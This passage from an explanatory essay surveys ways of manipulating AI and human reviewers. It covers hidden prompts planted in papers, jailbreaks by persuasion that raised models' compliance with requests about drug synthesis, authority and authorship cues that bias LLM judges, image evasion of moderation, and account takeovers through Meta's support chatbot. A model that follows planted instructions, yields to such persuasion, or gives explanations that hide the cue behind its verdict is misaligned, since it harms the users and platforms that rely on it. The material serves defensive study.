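One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the hidden prompts as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a neutral instruction would catch them just as well, whereas all of these prompts would have benefited the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took the same view in a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It compared hiding such prompts to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. ICML did accept hidden prompts meant to detect AI use.

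ICML used that exception the following year in what amounted to a large field test. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers put hidden instructions in every submitted paper for any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

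The organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers among them. In each of these cases a person was formally responsible for the review and submitted text that a hidden instruction had shaped. The count can't show how many reviewers noticed the instruction, because those who did could remove the phrases and escape detection. (NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid prompts in its 2026 papers, and some researchers objected, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.)

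How much a hidden request for praise raises a paper's review score depends strongly on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers with and without such a request. The displayed page showed an ordinary notice in its place. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, 71% rose to 8 or more with Gemini 3 Flash, but fewer than 2% did with GPT-5.4.

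The two figures cover different shares of the papers. Gemini 3 Flash had already given most papers at least an 8 without any encouragement, so the 71% applies to a minority of them, while GPT-5.4 had scored nearly all of them below 8. Results also varied by conference. GPT-4o-mini raised over 90% of its low scores to 8 or more for two of the conferences, but 26% for the third. Still, the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 is too large for generous scoring alone to explain. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of the field, also reports that some models remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant.

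Models that resist a crude request for praise may still follow subtler instructions. The ICML organisers' phrases were harmless, and most of the leading models included them. The tests used different models and documents, so they aren't directly comparable, but a model could plausibly have learned to resist obvious manipulation and still follow an innocent-looking request. The user's instructions also matter, since Lin found that the hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

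Training against hidden prompts has helped only a little so far. In *SafeReview* (2026), prompts optimised to deceive AI reviewers raised the average rating these reviewers gave from 5.72 to 7.33. Training the reviewer against an improving attacker still left a false positive rate of 37–45%, one to four percentage points lower than with simpler training.

How a system divides the work may matter more. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on 50 rejected papers with manipulations that human reviewers had never seen. One system was only mildly affected, possibly because its final reviewer never received the hidden instruction and worked from the other reviews. A platform could similarly have one model describe a post and a second model, which never receives the original text, decide whether the post breaks the rules. The first model could still pass on a distorted description.

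People can also ignore things on the page that influence a model. The overview describes studies in which rewording a paper's abstract without changing its meaning raised its scores from AI reviewers. Such a paper contains no hidden text, and a person comparing the two versions might see nothing wrong with either.

Invisible instructions can't influence a human reviewer who doesn't see them, but the reviewer can miss the harm they do when they target something else. Suppose a web page contains hidden text aimed at visitors' AI shopping assistants. A moderator who looks at the displayed page has no reason to object to it. A filter that reads the underlying text might recognise the instruction, so the person is more likely to miss the harm in this case.

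### Showing the model the page

Many models accept images, so one obvious countermeasure is to give the model a picture of the page as users see it. This works well for ordinary, legible text. Most of the models tested by Li, Zhou and colleagues read plain words in an image almost without error. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), software extracted the text from AI-generated images and passed it to a toxicity filter. This method caught 91% of the offensive samples from the generator that produced the clearest lettering.

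Showing a model a picture of the text might also help it read the disguised reviews from the study by Yang and colleagues. Most people could read the phrases, and a picture would restore the emphasis and layout that the token sequence leaves out. But the researchers tested only text moderation systems, so this has not been shown.

*Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) found that image size also affected whether vision-language models detected harmful words drawn with many small text characters. At full size, a model may focus on the small characters. Shrinking the picture can blur them together and make the large letters they form stand out, much as stepping back does for a person.

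The same idea helps with optical illusions. When Qu and colleagues blurred the pictures and increased their contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and the best classifier's rose from 21% to 82%. Moderators could also use blurred or shrunken copies, since the annotators used them to find the 540 messages they had missed.

Those detection rates leave out false alarms, which are a serious problem. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) included similar illusions that hid harmless digits and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful images caught and the share of harmless images passed. Random guessing scores 50%. Simple image filters reached at most about 60%, and a model trained on the original pictures alone reached 79.5%. The paper's own system, which compares the original picture and six altered versions of it with a library of known slurs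 and symbols, reached 93.2%.

Balanced accuracy B converts directly into the separation measure:

separation = 2B − 1

So the simple filters score about 0.20, the model trained on the original pictures 0.59, and the full system 0.86. Detecting hidden shapes better is of limited use if the filter can't distinguish a slur from a digit. The full system also had a library of the messages to look for, and the harmless pictures in the test all hid digits. A platform wouldn't always have these advantages, and the system's false alarm rate on ordinary holiday photos could be quite different.

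If the model receives only a picture of the page, instructions hidden in the file's text never reach it. But then the platform can't discover that someone tried to manipulate the filter, or that the page contains instructions for other people's AI assistants. Lin instead recommends using software to extract the text stored in the file, separately read the text visible in a picture of the page, and compare the two.

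*PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool based on this comparison. The tool flags text only if it is missing from the visible page and also resembles an instruction to a language model. Requiring both conditions should prevent many false alarms, since software often misreads words in images and some legitimate documents contain visible example prompts. The second condition could also cause the tool to miss a hidden instruction that doesn't look like one.

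*CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a detector that inspects only a document's stored text may miss an attack visible in the page image, while one that reads only the image may miss content hidden in the file. Human moderators normally see only the image, so they would need software to show them the hidden content.

The picture a platform checks may also differ from the one users' devices display. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* that a single image file can present one picture to an automated checker and another to a viewer. Six commercial moderation services and nine vision-language models missed the sexual content in all 100 test images.

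## Persuasion used on models and on people

Persuasion works on a person or model that has understood the request, unlike hidden text and altered letters, which work because the reviewer misses part of a post. A compliment, a favour or an expert's name makes the person or model more likely to grant the request, so the usual result is a compliance error.

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, groups the techniques that work on people into seven principles. People tend to defer to experts and officials (authority), to act consistently with what they have already agreed to (commitment), to help people they like (liking), and to return favours (reciprocity). They also tend to want things that are about to run out (scarcity), to do what similar people do (social proof), and to favour members of their own group, such as their family (unity). Fraudsters who call support staff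 use the same appeals.

### An experiment with 126,000 conversations

Cialdini and six colleagues tested all seven principles of persuasion on language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make regulated substances. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They are also the smaller, cheaper models in their ranges, and newer versions have since replaced them.

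The researchers chose six substances from US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a chemical used to make other drugs. For each principle they wrote a pair of prompts, one that used the principle and a control without it that was similar in length, tone and context. They ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations (3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompt types × 500 runs).

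Another model graded each answer as a refusal, a partial answer that left out key details, or a full answer. Its grades correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73, which is good but not perfect. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the raters checked 70 conversations and that the compliance rates count partial answers as well as full ones.

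Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion:

| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, so the effect is not specific to one company's safety training.

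Meincke and colleagues warn against treating these results as a general ranking of the principles, because the effect depended heavily on how they worded each one. Compliance with the control prompts, which were not meant to persuade, ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice as large as the average effect of persuasion. The control prompt for social proof got more compliance than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity.

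Each principle had only one pair of prompts, so its 18,000 conversations measure the effect of that wording very precisely but are much weaker evidence about the principle in general. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports one case in which an appeal to a family tie raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request from 6% to 66%. The average rise for unity was about a third as large.

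The choice of substances also affects the result. The researchers ran a pilot and kept only substances that the models sometimes refused to discuss and sometimes helped with. This was reasonable because persuasion can't raise compliance that is already at 100% and may have no effect on a model that always refuses. But it means that 35.3% doesn't measure how often these models help people make drugs, and the effect could be much smaller for requests that models refuse more firmly.

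The team's earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a far larger effect. The researchers tried the seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. In 28,000 conversations, they asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. The principles raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.

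Wording mattered even more in this study, where compliance with the seven control prompts for the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. When the team added three more insults and two more drugs, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points, down from 39. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion increased compliance in only half of the conversations, because in the others the model nearly always complied or nearly always refused.

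The drop from 39 points to 16 between the two studies suggests that newer models are harder to persuade. But the researchers also changed the requests, the prompts and the grading, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the models.

### The same principles in experiments on people

Neither study included people, so the human evidence comes from older research on very different requests. The human version of the commitment experiment is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request first and a larger one later. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives in California and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in their homes listing household products. Of those who received only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

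Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. Meta-analyses from the 1980s, each pooling many experiments, found an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between the small first request and later agreement. In a 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, nearly half of the experiments found no effect or the opposite effect. The technique probably works on people, but not reliably.

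For two groups of equal size, agreement rates convert to the same scale:

r = (p₁ − p₀) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

Here p₀ is the agreement rate without the technique, p₁ is the rate with it, and p is the average of the two.

| | Without | With | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housewives in 1966, foot-in-the-door | 22% | 53% | 0.32 |
| Later experiments on people, foot-in-the-door | – | – | 0.1–0.2 |
| Three reasoning models, commitment | 47% | 83% | 0.38 |
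| Three reasoning models, all seven principles | 35.3% | 51.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini, all seven principles | 33.4% | 72.1% | 0.39 |

In 2025 Meincke and colleagues described the effects on GPT-4o mini as an order of magnitude larger than those typical in social science. But the average effect on the reasoning models is about the same size as the average foot-in-the-door effect on people. The effect of commitment is still two to four times that size.

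Stanley Milgram did the best-known research on authority. In his 1963 study, an experimenter told 40 men to give another man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 of them (65%) continued to the maximum. In another version, the orders came from someone who appeared to be an ordinary volunteer, and only 4 of 20 participants (20%) continued to the end. This version is rather like a control prompt, since it keeps the order but removes the authority. The 45-point difference is much larger than the 10 points that authority added in the reasoning models.

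Obedience has held up fairly well in replications. Jerry Burger's 2009 replication stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, since that is when the supposed victim first demands to be released. Of Burger's participants, 70% were prepared to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. But the rate depends heavily on the situation. Nick Haslam and colleagues found in 2014 that about 44% of participants obeyed fully across 21 of Milgram's variations. Compliance varied even more between the two hospital experiments described earlier.

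The experiments on people and models differ too much for these figures to show that models are more susceptible than people to commitment and less susceptible to authority. Milgram's experimenter stood in the room and insisted, whereas the models received a few words of text. Foot-in-the-door researchers usually ask people for something harmless that takes time or money. The models gave up nothing by complying, but their developers had trained them to refuse.

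The percentages also have different meanings. In the human experiments each person decided once, so 53% means about half of the people agreed. The model percentages come from only three models, each answering the same prompts repeatedly. An attacker can often start a new conversation after a model refuses, whereas a person who has just refused will probably remember the request. If a model complies 35% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%.

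Persuasion is therefore a shared vulnerability in that it makes both people and models more likely to comply. Whether it affects one more than the other is unknown, because none of these experiments used the same request on both.

### Do models inherit human susceptibility?

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that the models act as if they had human motives. Their explanation is that models pick up this susceptibility from human text. The argument has four premises:

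1. Human writing contains many passages in which a social cue comes before agreement. People in these passages follow an expert's advice, for instance, or return a favour.
2. A model that learns to predict the next word in such writing also learns that the cue makes agreement more likely.
3. Developers then train the model on human ratings of its answers. Raters prefer polite and cooperative answers, which strengthens the pattern.
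4. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't completely override the pattern.

If all four are true, a cue that makes people more likely to agree should also make models more likely to agree, even to requests they should refuse. If this argument is right, a new trick that works on people, even one outside these seven principles, may well work on models too, and a platform shouldn't expect a filter and a moderator to fail independently.

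The researchers present this as the most plausible account but don't claim to have shown it. They didn't count how often cues precede agreement in training data, and the 2025 paper describes most of these patterns as likely or suspected. Human writing also contains many warnings about flatterers and fake experts, and a model could learn suspicion from them.

During testing, the reasoning models occasionally wrote that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, as it does with people, so they had to make some appeals subtler. This looks human, but it also exposes a weakness in the argument that models inherit human responses to persuasion. That argument can explain compliance as inherited deference and resistance as inherited suspicion, so it can't predict which will occur.

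Models appear to be swayed more by some sources than by others. Meincke and Shapiro say that models are more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled test, which gave models earlier answers to questions from three datasets and varied only who had supposedly written them. The models changed their own answers much more often when the earlier ones were attributed to human experts than to friends or other language models, even though those answers were no better. One would expect this from models that learned from people who trust experts.

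Similar behaviour can still have different causes. People may give in to a foot-in-the-door request because they want to be consistent or have come to see themselves as helpful. A language model produces text that fits what came before, and in the commitment prompts the earlier text included the model's own answer to an easier chemistry question. The model may simply have continued the pattern of answering. In the published example, the control conversation contains no earlier question, so the two versions differ in more than commitment.

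Appeals to authority may also work without social pressure. An expert is more likely than a stranger to have a legitimate reason for asking about a dangerous chemical, so a model could comply more often because it reasonably infers from a false claim of expertise that the request is more likely to be legitimate. In that case, the system would need to check credentials, and training the model to resist social pressure would not fix the problem.

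Two experiments that the persuasion studies did not run could test the argument more directly. Researchers could compare the same model before and after its training on human ratings, or train small models on text with the relevant patterns removed.

### Different models, different weaknesses

Another objection is that models vary more than the argument suggests. Large models learn from heavily overlapping text, so if the text is the main cause, one might expect the same appeals to work best on all of them.

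In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) found that the most effective persuasion principle varied by model. They had a model rewrite 520 harmful requests using each of the seven principles, then tried the rewrites on six open models. Authority was the most effective principle on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least effective on Llama 3. Scarcity was the most effective on three models, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. The main similarity was that reciprocity was the least effective principle on five of the six models.

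Commitment ranked fifth or sixth for every model, although it had by far the largest effect in the 126,000-conversation experiment. The results probably differ because the two studies used the same name for quite different techniques. Each rewritten request was a single message, so it could mention consistency but couldn't build on a real earlier agreement.

The overall success rates in this study are hard to interpret because each plain request had one attempt, while a persuasive request counted as successful if any of its seven versions worked. On the open model Vicuna, 19.4% of the plain requests succeeded, compared with 72% of the persuasive ones. At the plain rate, seven independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time without any persuasion. On Phi-4, the plain rate was 0.8%, so seven attempts would succeed at least once about 5% of the time, well below the 29%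 that persuasion achieved. Persuasion therefore probably helped on Phi-4, but extra attempts could account for the whole increase on Vicuna.

Attacks that continue over several messages are also effective. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker that draws on 40 persuasion techniques and adapts to the target's replies. It succeeded in 87.3% of cases on average across four models, more than the other methods compared. Here too, a different set of appeals worked on each model. The researchers describe the models as having different psychological profiles, but call this interpretation a conjecture.

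The result only modestly supports the inheritance argument. The attacker learned by trial and error what worked on a particular model, and some of that may have little to do with how people respond to persuasion. But removing the parts of the method based on persuasion theory made the attacks less successful, which suggests that the psychology helped.

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks shared in online communities and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological attacks worked significantly better than technical ones, and success on one model poorly predicted success on another. The psychological category was broad, however, and included role-play and storytelling. The sample also came from what users chose to share, which probably favours attacks that are easy to write and fun to read about.

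The inheritance argument could still be right even though models vary in which attacks work on them. People also differ in what persuades them, and two models with similar training data may have had very different safety training. But this variation makes human psychology a poor guide to which attack will work on which model, though it may still be a good source of ideas for attacks.

### Persuading a reviewer who only classifies

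All of these jailbreaks targeted chatbots that could give the attacker something, not reviewers who only label content. But an author can still try to influence a filter or moderator by putting persuasive claims in the content, such as a statement that an expert has approved it.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasion affects how 14 language models grade mathematics. The researchers added a sentence or so of persuasion to wrong solutions and left the mathematics unchanged. They used seven techniques that overlap with Cialdini's, including flattery, pity, claims of expert approval and claims that most people agreed. The models scored each solution from 0 to 5.

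The effects were small. The largest average increase was 8%, or about 0.3 points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo when the text included a claim that the solution matched the model's earlier judgments. When a model instead chose the better of two wrong solutions, persuasion raised one side's win rate from 36% to 42% at most. Combining two techniques worked better than using one, with increases of up to about 11%.

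Persuasion often lowered the scores GPT-4o gave. Claims of expert approval did so on five of the six sets of problems, and claims of majority agreement did so on all six, by 2.6–6.5%. A platform should probably welcome this when a solution is wrong, but the model could also mark down correct solutions. The study included no correct solutions as controls, so it can't show whether this happens.

An instruction to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques on one model but not others. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before grading tended to make the problem worse, because the explanation often included the persuasive sentence.

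Invented references are another way to claim authority. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues gave people and models the same answers with and without fake references. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues cite that study in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) as evidence that authority cues can sway both people and models. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also found that fake references changed models' judgments, and that the size of the change depended on the reference's format.

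In a larger test, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) used more than 220,000 prompts that paired true and false claims with real and invented references. Adding any reference made all seven models hallucinate, or produce false information, more often. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented reference accompanied a true claim, so the models were not simply accepting whatever claim came with a reference. The effect was fairly small for legal claims.

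The journal's prestige and the authors' names made almost no difference. That counts somewhat against the inheritance argument, since people who defer to references would presumably defer more to a famous journal than to an obscure one. The models seem to have reacted more to the presence of a reference than to its authority.

### When the label is the only thing that changes

Two studies tested people and models on the same texts and changed only the stated author. The studies reached opposite conclusions about whether people or models are easier to influence.

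Nahar and colleagues showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, and asked them to rate how logical each one was from 1 to 5. They told four groups that the author was, respectively, a person, an AI, a person with AI help or an AI with human help, and told a fifth group nothing about the author. People had actually written all the comments with AI help. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same authorship labels.

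People rated the flawed comments 2.40 on average without a label and 3.35 when a label named a human author. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and received similar ratings under every label, so the human label shrank the gap between sound and flawed comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. People who believed a human had written the comments also spent less time on them but were just as confident.

The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. Gemini rated good arguments about 1.2 points higher than bad ones, and the other two models each rated them about 0.7 points higher. People who saw no label distinguished good arguments from bad ones better than any of the models, while people who saw a "human" label did worse than all of them. The comparison is rough, since people and models may use a five-point scale differently. But it suggests that hiding a misleading label could improve judgments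 more than replacing the person with a model would.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that authorship labels influenced models more than people. They gave 556 people and 13 models pairs of short literary passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. Some evaluators saw the correct labels and others saw them reversed. People chose the GPT-4 passage 47.8% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 61.5% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. For the models, the difference was 34.3 points.

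All 13 models showed a larger bias than the people did. The models' results were similar with neutral labels that left out Queneau's famous name. Haverals and Martin conclude that models have absorbed a human prejudice against machine-made art and amplified it.

Differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. Whether an argument is fallacious has a correct answer, but literary style is partly a matter of taste, so a label can more easily influence the choice. Haverals and Martin also showed two passages side by side with contrasting labels, while Nahar and colleagues showed a single comment with a single label. The models were different too, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most biased in the literary study, was among the oldest.

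Taste can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the literary exercises banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. Models chose that version in 29% of runs when the label was correct and in 64% when the label named a human author. The same change in label lowered people's rate from 39% to 18%. Each percentage is based on fewer than 40 answers. Models often have trouble counting letters because they receive text as tokens, and a reviewer who can't easily check a rule may depend more on the label.

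The reasons the models gave also changed with the labels. In a second experiment with 14 models, Haverals and Martin compared pairs of explanations that the same model had written about the same two passages with the labels reversed. The model switched its choice in about a third of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the exercise, they favoured different passages on that point 30% of the time. For clarity, the figure was only 9%.

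A model's explanation of its choice may not reveal that a label influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert to those labelled as coming from an ordinary person, and preferred both to answers labelled as coming from a language model or an unknown source. They also preferred answers with a recent date, but most of the models almost never mentioned the date when they explained their choice. A moderator who checks a filter's explanation for signs of manipulation could therefore find a sensible argument about the content and no mention of the cue that decided the verdict.

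None of these studies involved moderation decisions, and labels may have less influence on decisions made under a clear policy than on judgments of logic or style. If the policy doesn't depend on who wrote a post, a platform can hide the author's identity from both the filter and the moderator. That won't work for claims in the post itself, or for rules that make exceptions for certain speakers, such as news organisations. In those cases someone has to check whether the claim is true.

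## False identities and invented emergencies

Whether a claim is true matters more when the reviewer can grant access or disclose information. A support agent can reset a password, appeals staff can return a disabled account to the person who says they own it, and the teams that answer police requests can give out a user's address. All of them have to decide whether people are who they claim to be.

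An impostor may succeed because the story persuades the reviewer, as an expert's title can, or because the reviewer has no working way to verify the claim, in which case the story hardly matters.

### Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, a chatbot for people who have lost access to their accounts. The attackers claimed to own the accounts and asked the assistant to use a new email address. The system then sent a password reset to that address.

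Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Some people may have known about the flaw before the breach began, as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

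The filing lists 20,225 people affected. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, give a higher but compatible figure from internal Meta documents. About 34,000 accounts were affected in some way, attackers got into about 20,000 of them, and more than 3,500 had their usernames changed. Short usernames can sell for thousands of dollars. Even the lower figure may be slightly too high. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the count for that state as an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the real owners.

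The most famous account linked to the attack is the Obama White House's, which had been dormant since 2017 before pro-Iranian posts appeared on it. Isaac and Tan attribute the takeover to the assistant. But Meta confirmed only that the account was hacked and disputed that the hacker used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Neither side has published conclusive evidence.

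Meta says the assistant "worked properly" and a bug elsewhere caused the breach. Separate software was supposed to reject a request for a reset link if the address the user gave differed from the one on file. It didn't, so the link went to the attacker.

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attack, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required a security check on the affected accounts. It promised to fix the email comparison before relaunching the tool. Other AI support tools stayed available, according to the documents that Isaac and Tan describe.

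Some users reported new takeovers after Meta announced the fix. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* reports a Telegram channel's claim that Meta had removed a button and left the underlying system open. Nobody appears to have confirmed the claim. Some of the takeover reports may have come from people who received the reset notices and security questions Meta was sending to owners at the time.

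### Did two-factor authentication stop it?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it protected accounts from this attack. Android Authority reported that attackers bypassed it and that the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong had lost a secondary account that had it switched on. Engadget later corrected its article to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not taken them over.

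The corrected version is probably right. Meta told Nebraska that an attacker could log in after a reset only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers who published a video of the attack also said it failed against protected accounts. Their agreement is strong evidence because Meta had reason to play down the attack and the hackers had reason to exaggerate it.

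It also explains much of the confusion, because an owner whose password has suddenly changed may reasonably believe someone has broken in. Wong's account is an exception. Someone may have taken it over another way, but the published reports don't include the method.

### Was the assistant persuaded?

If Meta's explanation is accurate, the attackers hardly needed to persuade the assistant. Its job was to help people who were locked out, and people who have lost access to their old email address make the same request for honest reasons. The assistant could rely on other software to compare the addresses, but that software failed.

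Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug because it is selling similar assistants to other businesses. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. Given the persuasion experiments, that may well be true of chatbots in general. But to show that it happened here, someone would have to compare how the assistant responds to the same request with and without the false story, and nobody has published such a test.

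Meta's explanation also doesn't excuse how the company used the assistant. Meta let a chatbot start password resets and relied on a single check to keep impostors out.

The best-documented case involving people suggests that human support staff might not have checked who was asking before they changed anything, although The Next Web asserts that they would have.

### The calls to Clorox's help desk

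Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, had hired the IT company Cognizant to run its help desk. On 11 August 2023 someone phoned the desk several times, posing as Clorox employees, and got new passwords. In its lawsuit against Cognizant, Clorox estimates the resulting damage at $380 million, most of it from lost business while the company couldn't ship its products.

Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure Clorox says the agents should have followed. They were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool that let callers verify their identity and reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's MyID username and their manager's name. After any reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager.

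According to the complaint, the agents skipped all the required checks. In one recorded call, the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent offers him one. CPO Magazine reports that callers blamed an old phone for their trouble with login codes. CSO Online's *Clorox sues Cognizant for $380M over alleged helpdesk failures in cyberattack* adds that they called back several times that day about the same employee's login protection, and that agents reset it each time.

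These are Clorox's allegations, and it chose which parts of the calls to quote. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and blames Clorox's own security. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*.

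Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, said in a Reuters report that a fair judgment would require the full transcripts. But if the callers only had to ask, Reynolds said, "that's not social engineering" but negligence (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Records of how the agents treated genuine employees would help settle this. If the agents normally verified callers but made an exception for the impostor, the impostor probably persuaded them. If they gave passwords to everyone who asked, the impostor needed no skill. The published excerpts cover only the impostor's calls, so they lack the harmless controls that an experiment would include.

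The repeated calls are the best evidence that more careful judgment could have helped, because several resets for one employee in a day should look odd even to an agent who couldn't verify the caller. But if a different agent took each call, perhaps none of them saw the pattern.

### Forged emergency requests

Police normally need a subpoena or another legal order to get a user's private data from a platform. According to SecurityWeek, they can send an emergency data request when there is no time to get one, such as during a kidnapping or after a suicide threat. The platform's staff decide whether to disclose the data, often based on an email.

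Criminals forge emergency data requests to find out where people live or to steal their identities. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to people who sent forged requests in 2021. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were using compromised email accounts of American and foreign government agencies to send such requests.

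*Hackers Exploit Fake Emergency Data Requests to Access Sensitive Data* (2025), by the safety company Alice, describes sellers offering forged requests for as little as $100, some promising results within half an hour. These claims come from criminals' advertisements, so they are weak evidence of how often the forgeries work.

In 2022, the chat platform Discord described a verification failure. Its staff had confirmed that a request came from a genuine police email account, but Discord later learned that an attacker had taken over the account. The staff had followed a procedure that verified the account but not who was using it.

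Requests like these put the reviewer in a difficult position even without any persuasion. Let f be the share of requests that are forged, L the harm from giving data to an impostor, and D the harm from refusing in a real emergency. If the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of request apart, disclosing causes an expected harm of fL and refusing causes (1 − f)D. Disclosing is the better choice when

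f < D / (D + L)

If refusing a real emergency request is nine times as harmful as disclosing data to an impostor, the reviewer should disclose unless more than 90% of requests are forged. Even a careful and sceptical reviewer would therefore give data to some impostors. Alice describes the same dilemma, in which closer checks could delay help for someone whose life is in danger.

### Why people and models share this weakness

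The three cases failed at different points:

| Case | Intended check | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | Compare the new email address with the one on file | The software didn't do it properly |
| Clorox's help desk, as Clorox alleges | MyID, or a username and a manager's name | The agents skipped it |
| Discord's police request | Confirm that the email account belongs to the police | The attacker controlled the account |

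Persuasion may have played some part in all three cases, particularly at the help desk. But it isn't needed to explain any of the published evidence, and in the Discord case the reviewers did what their employer asked.

The separation measure used earlier shows why a better reviewer may not solve the problem. Count it as a miss when a reviewer approves an impostor and as a false alarm when they refuse a genuine owner. Suppose that nothing the reviewer can see differs between the two groups. A reviewer who approves a share a of all requests then approves that share of both groups, so the miss rate is a and the false alarm rate is 1 − a:

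separation = (1 − a) − (1 − a) = 0

When a request contains no clues about who sent it, a more suspicious reviewer approves fewer impostors but turns away real owners at the same rate as impostors. This is true of both people and models, trained or untrained. In practice, requests usually contain some clues, so a good reviewer can tell some impostors from owners, but an attacker who knows what a genuine request looks like can remove most of those clues.

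A missing check therefore leaves both human and model reviewers vulnerable. Unlike a shared susceptibility to flattery or authority, this weakness comes from the procedure around the reviewer. A platform that replaces its support staff with a model, or a model with staff, keeps the weakness unless it also changes the procedure.

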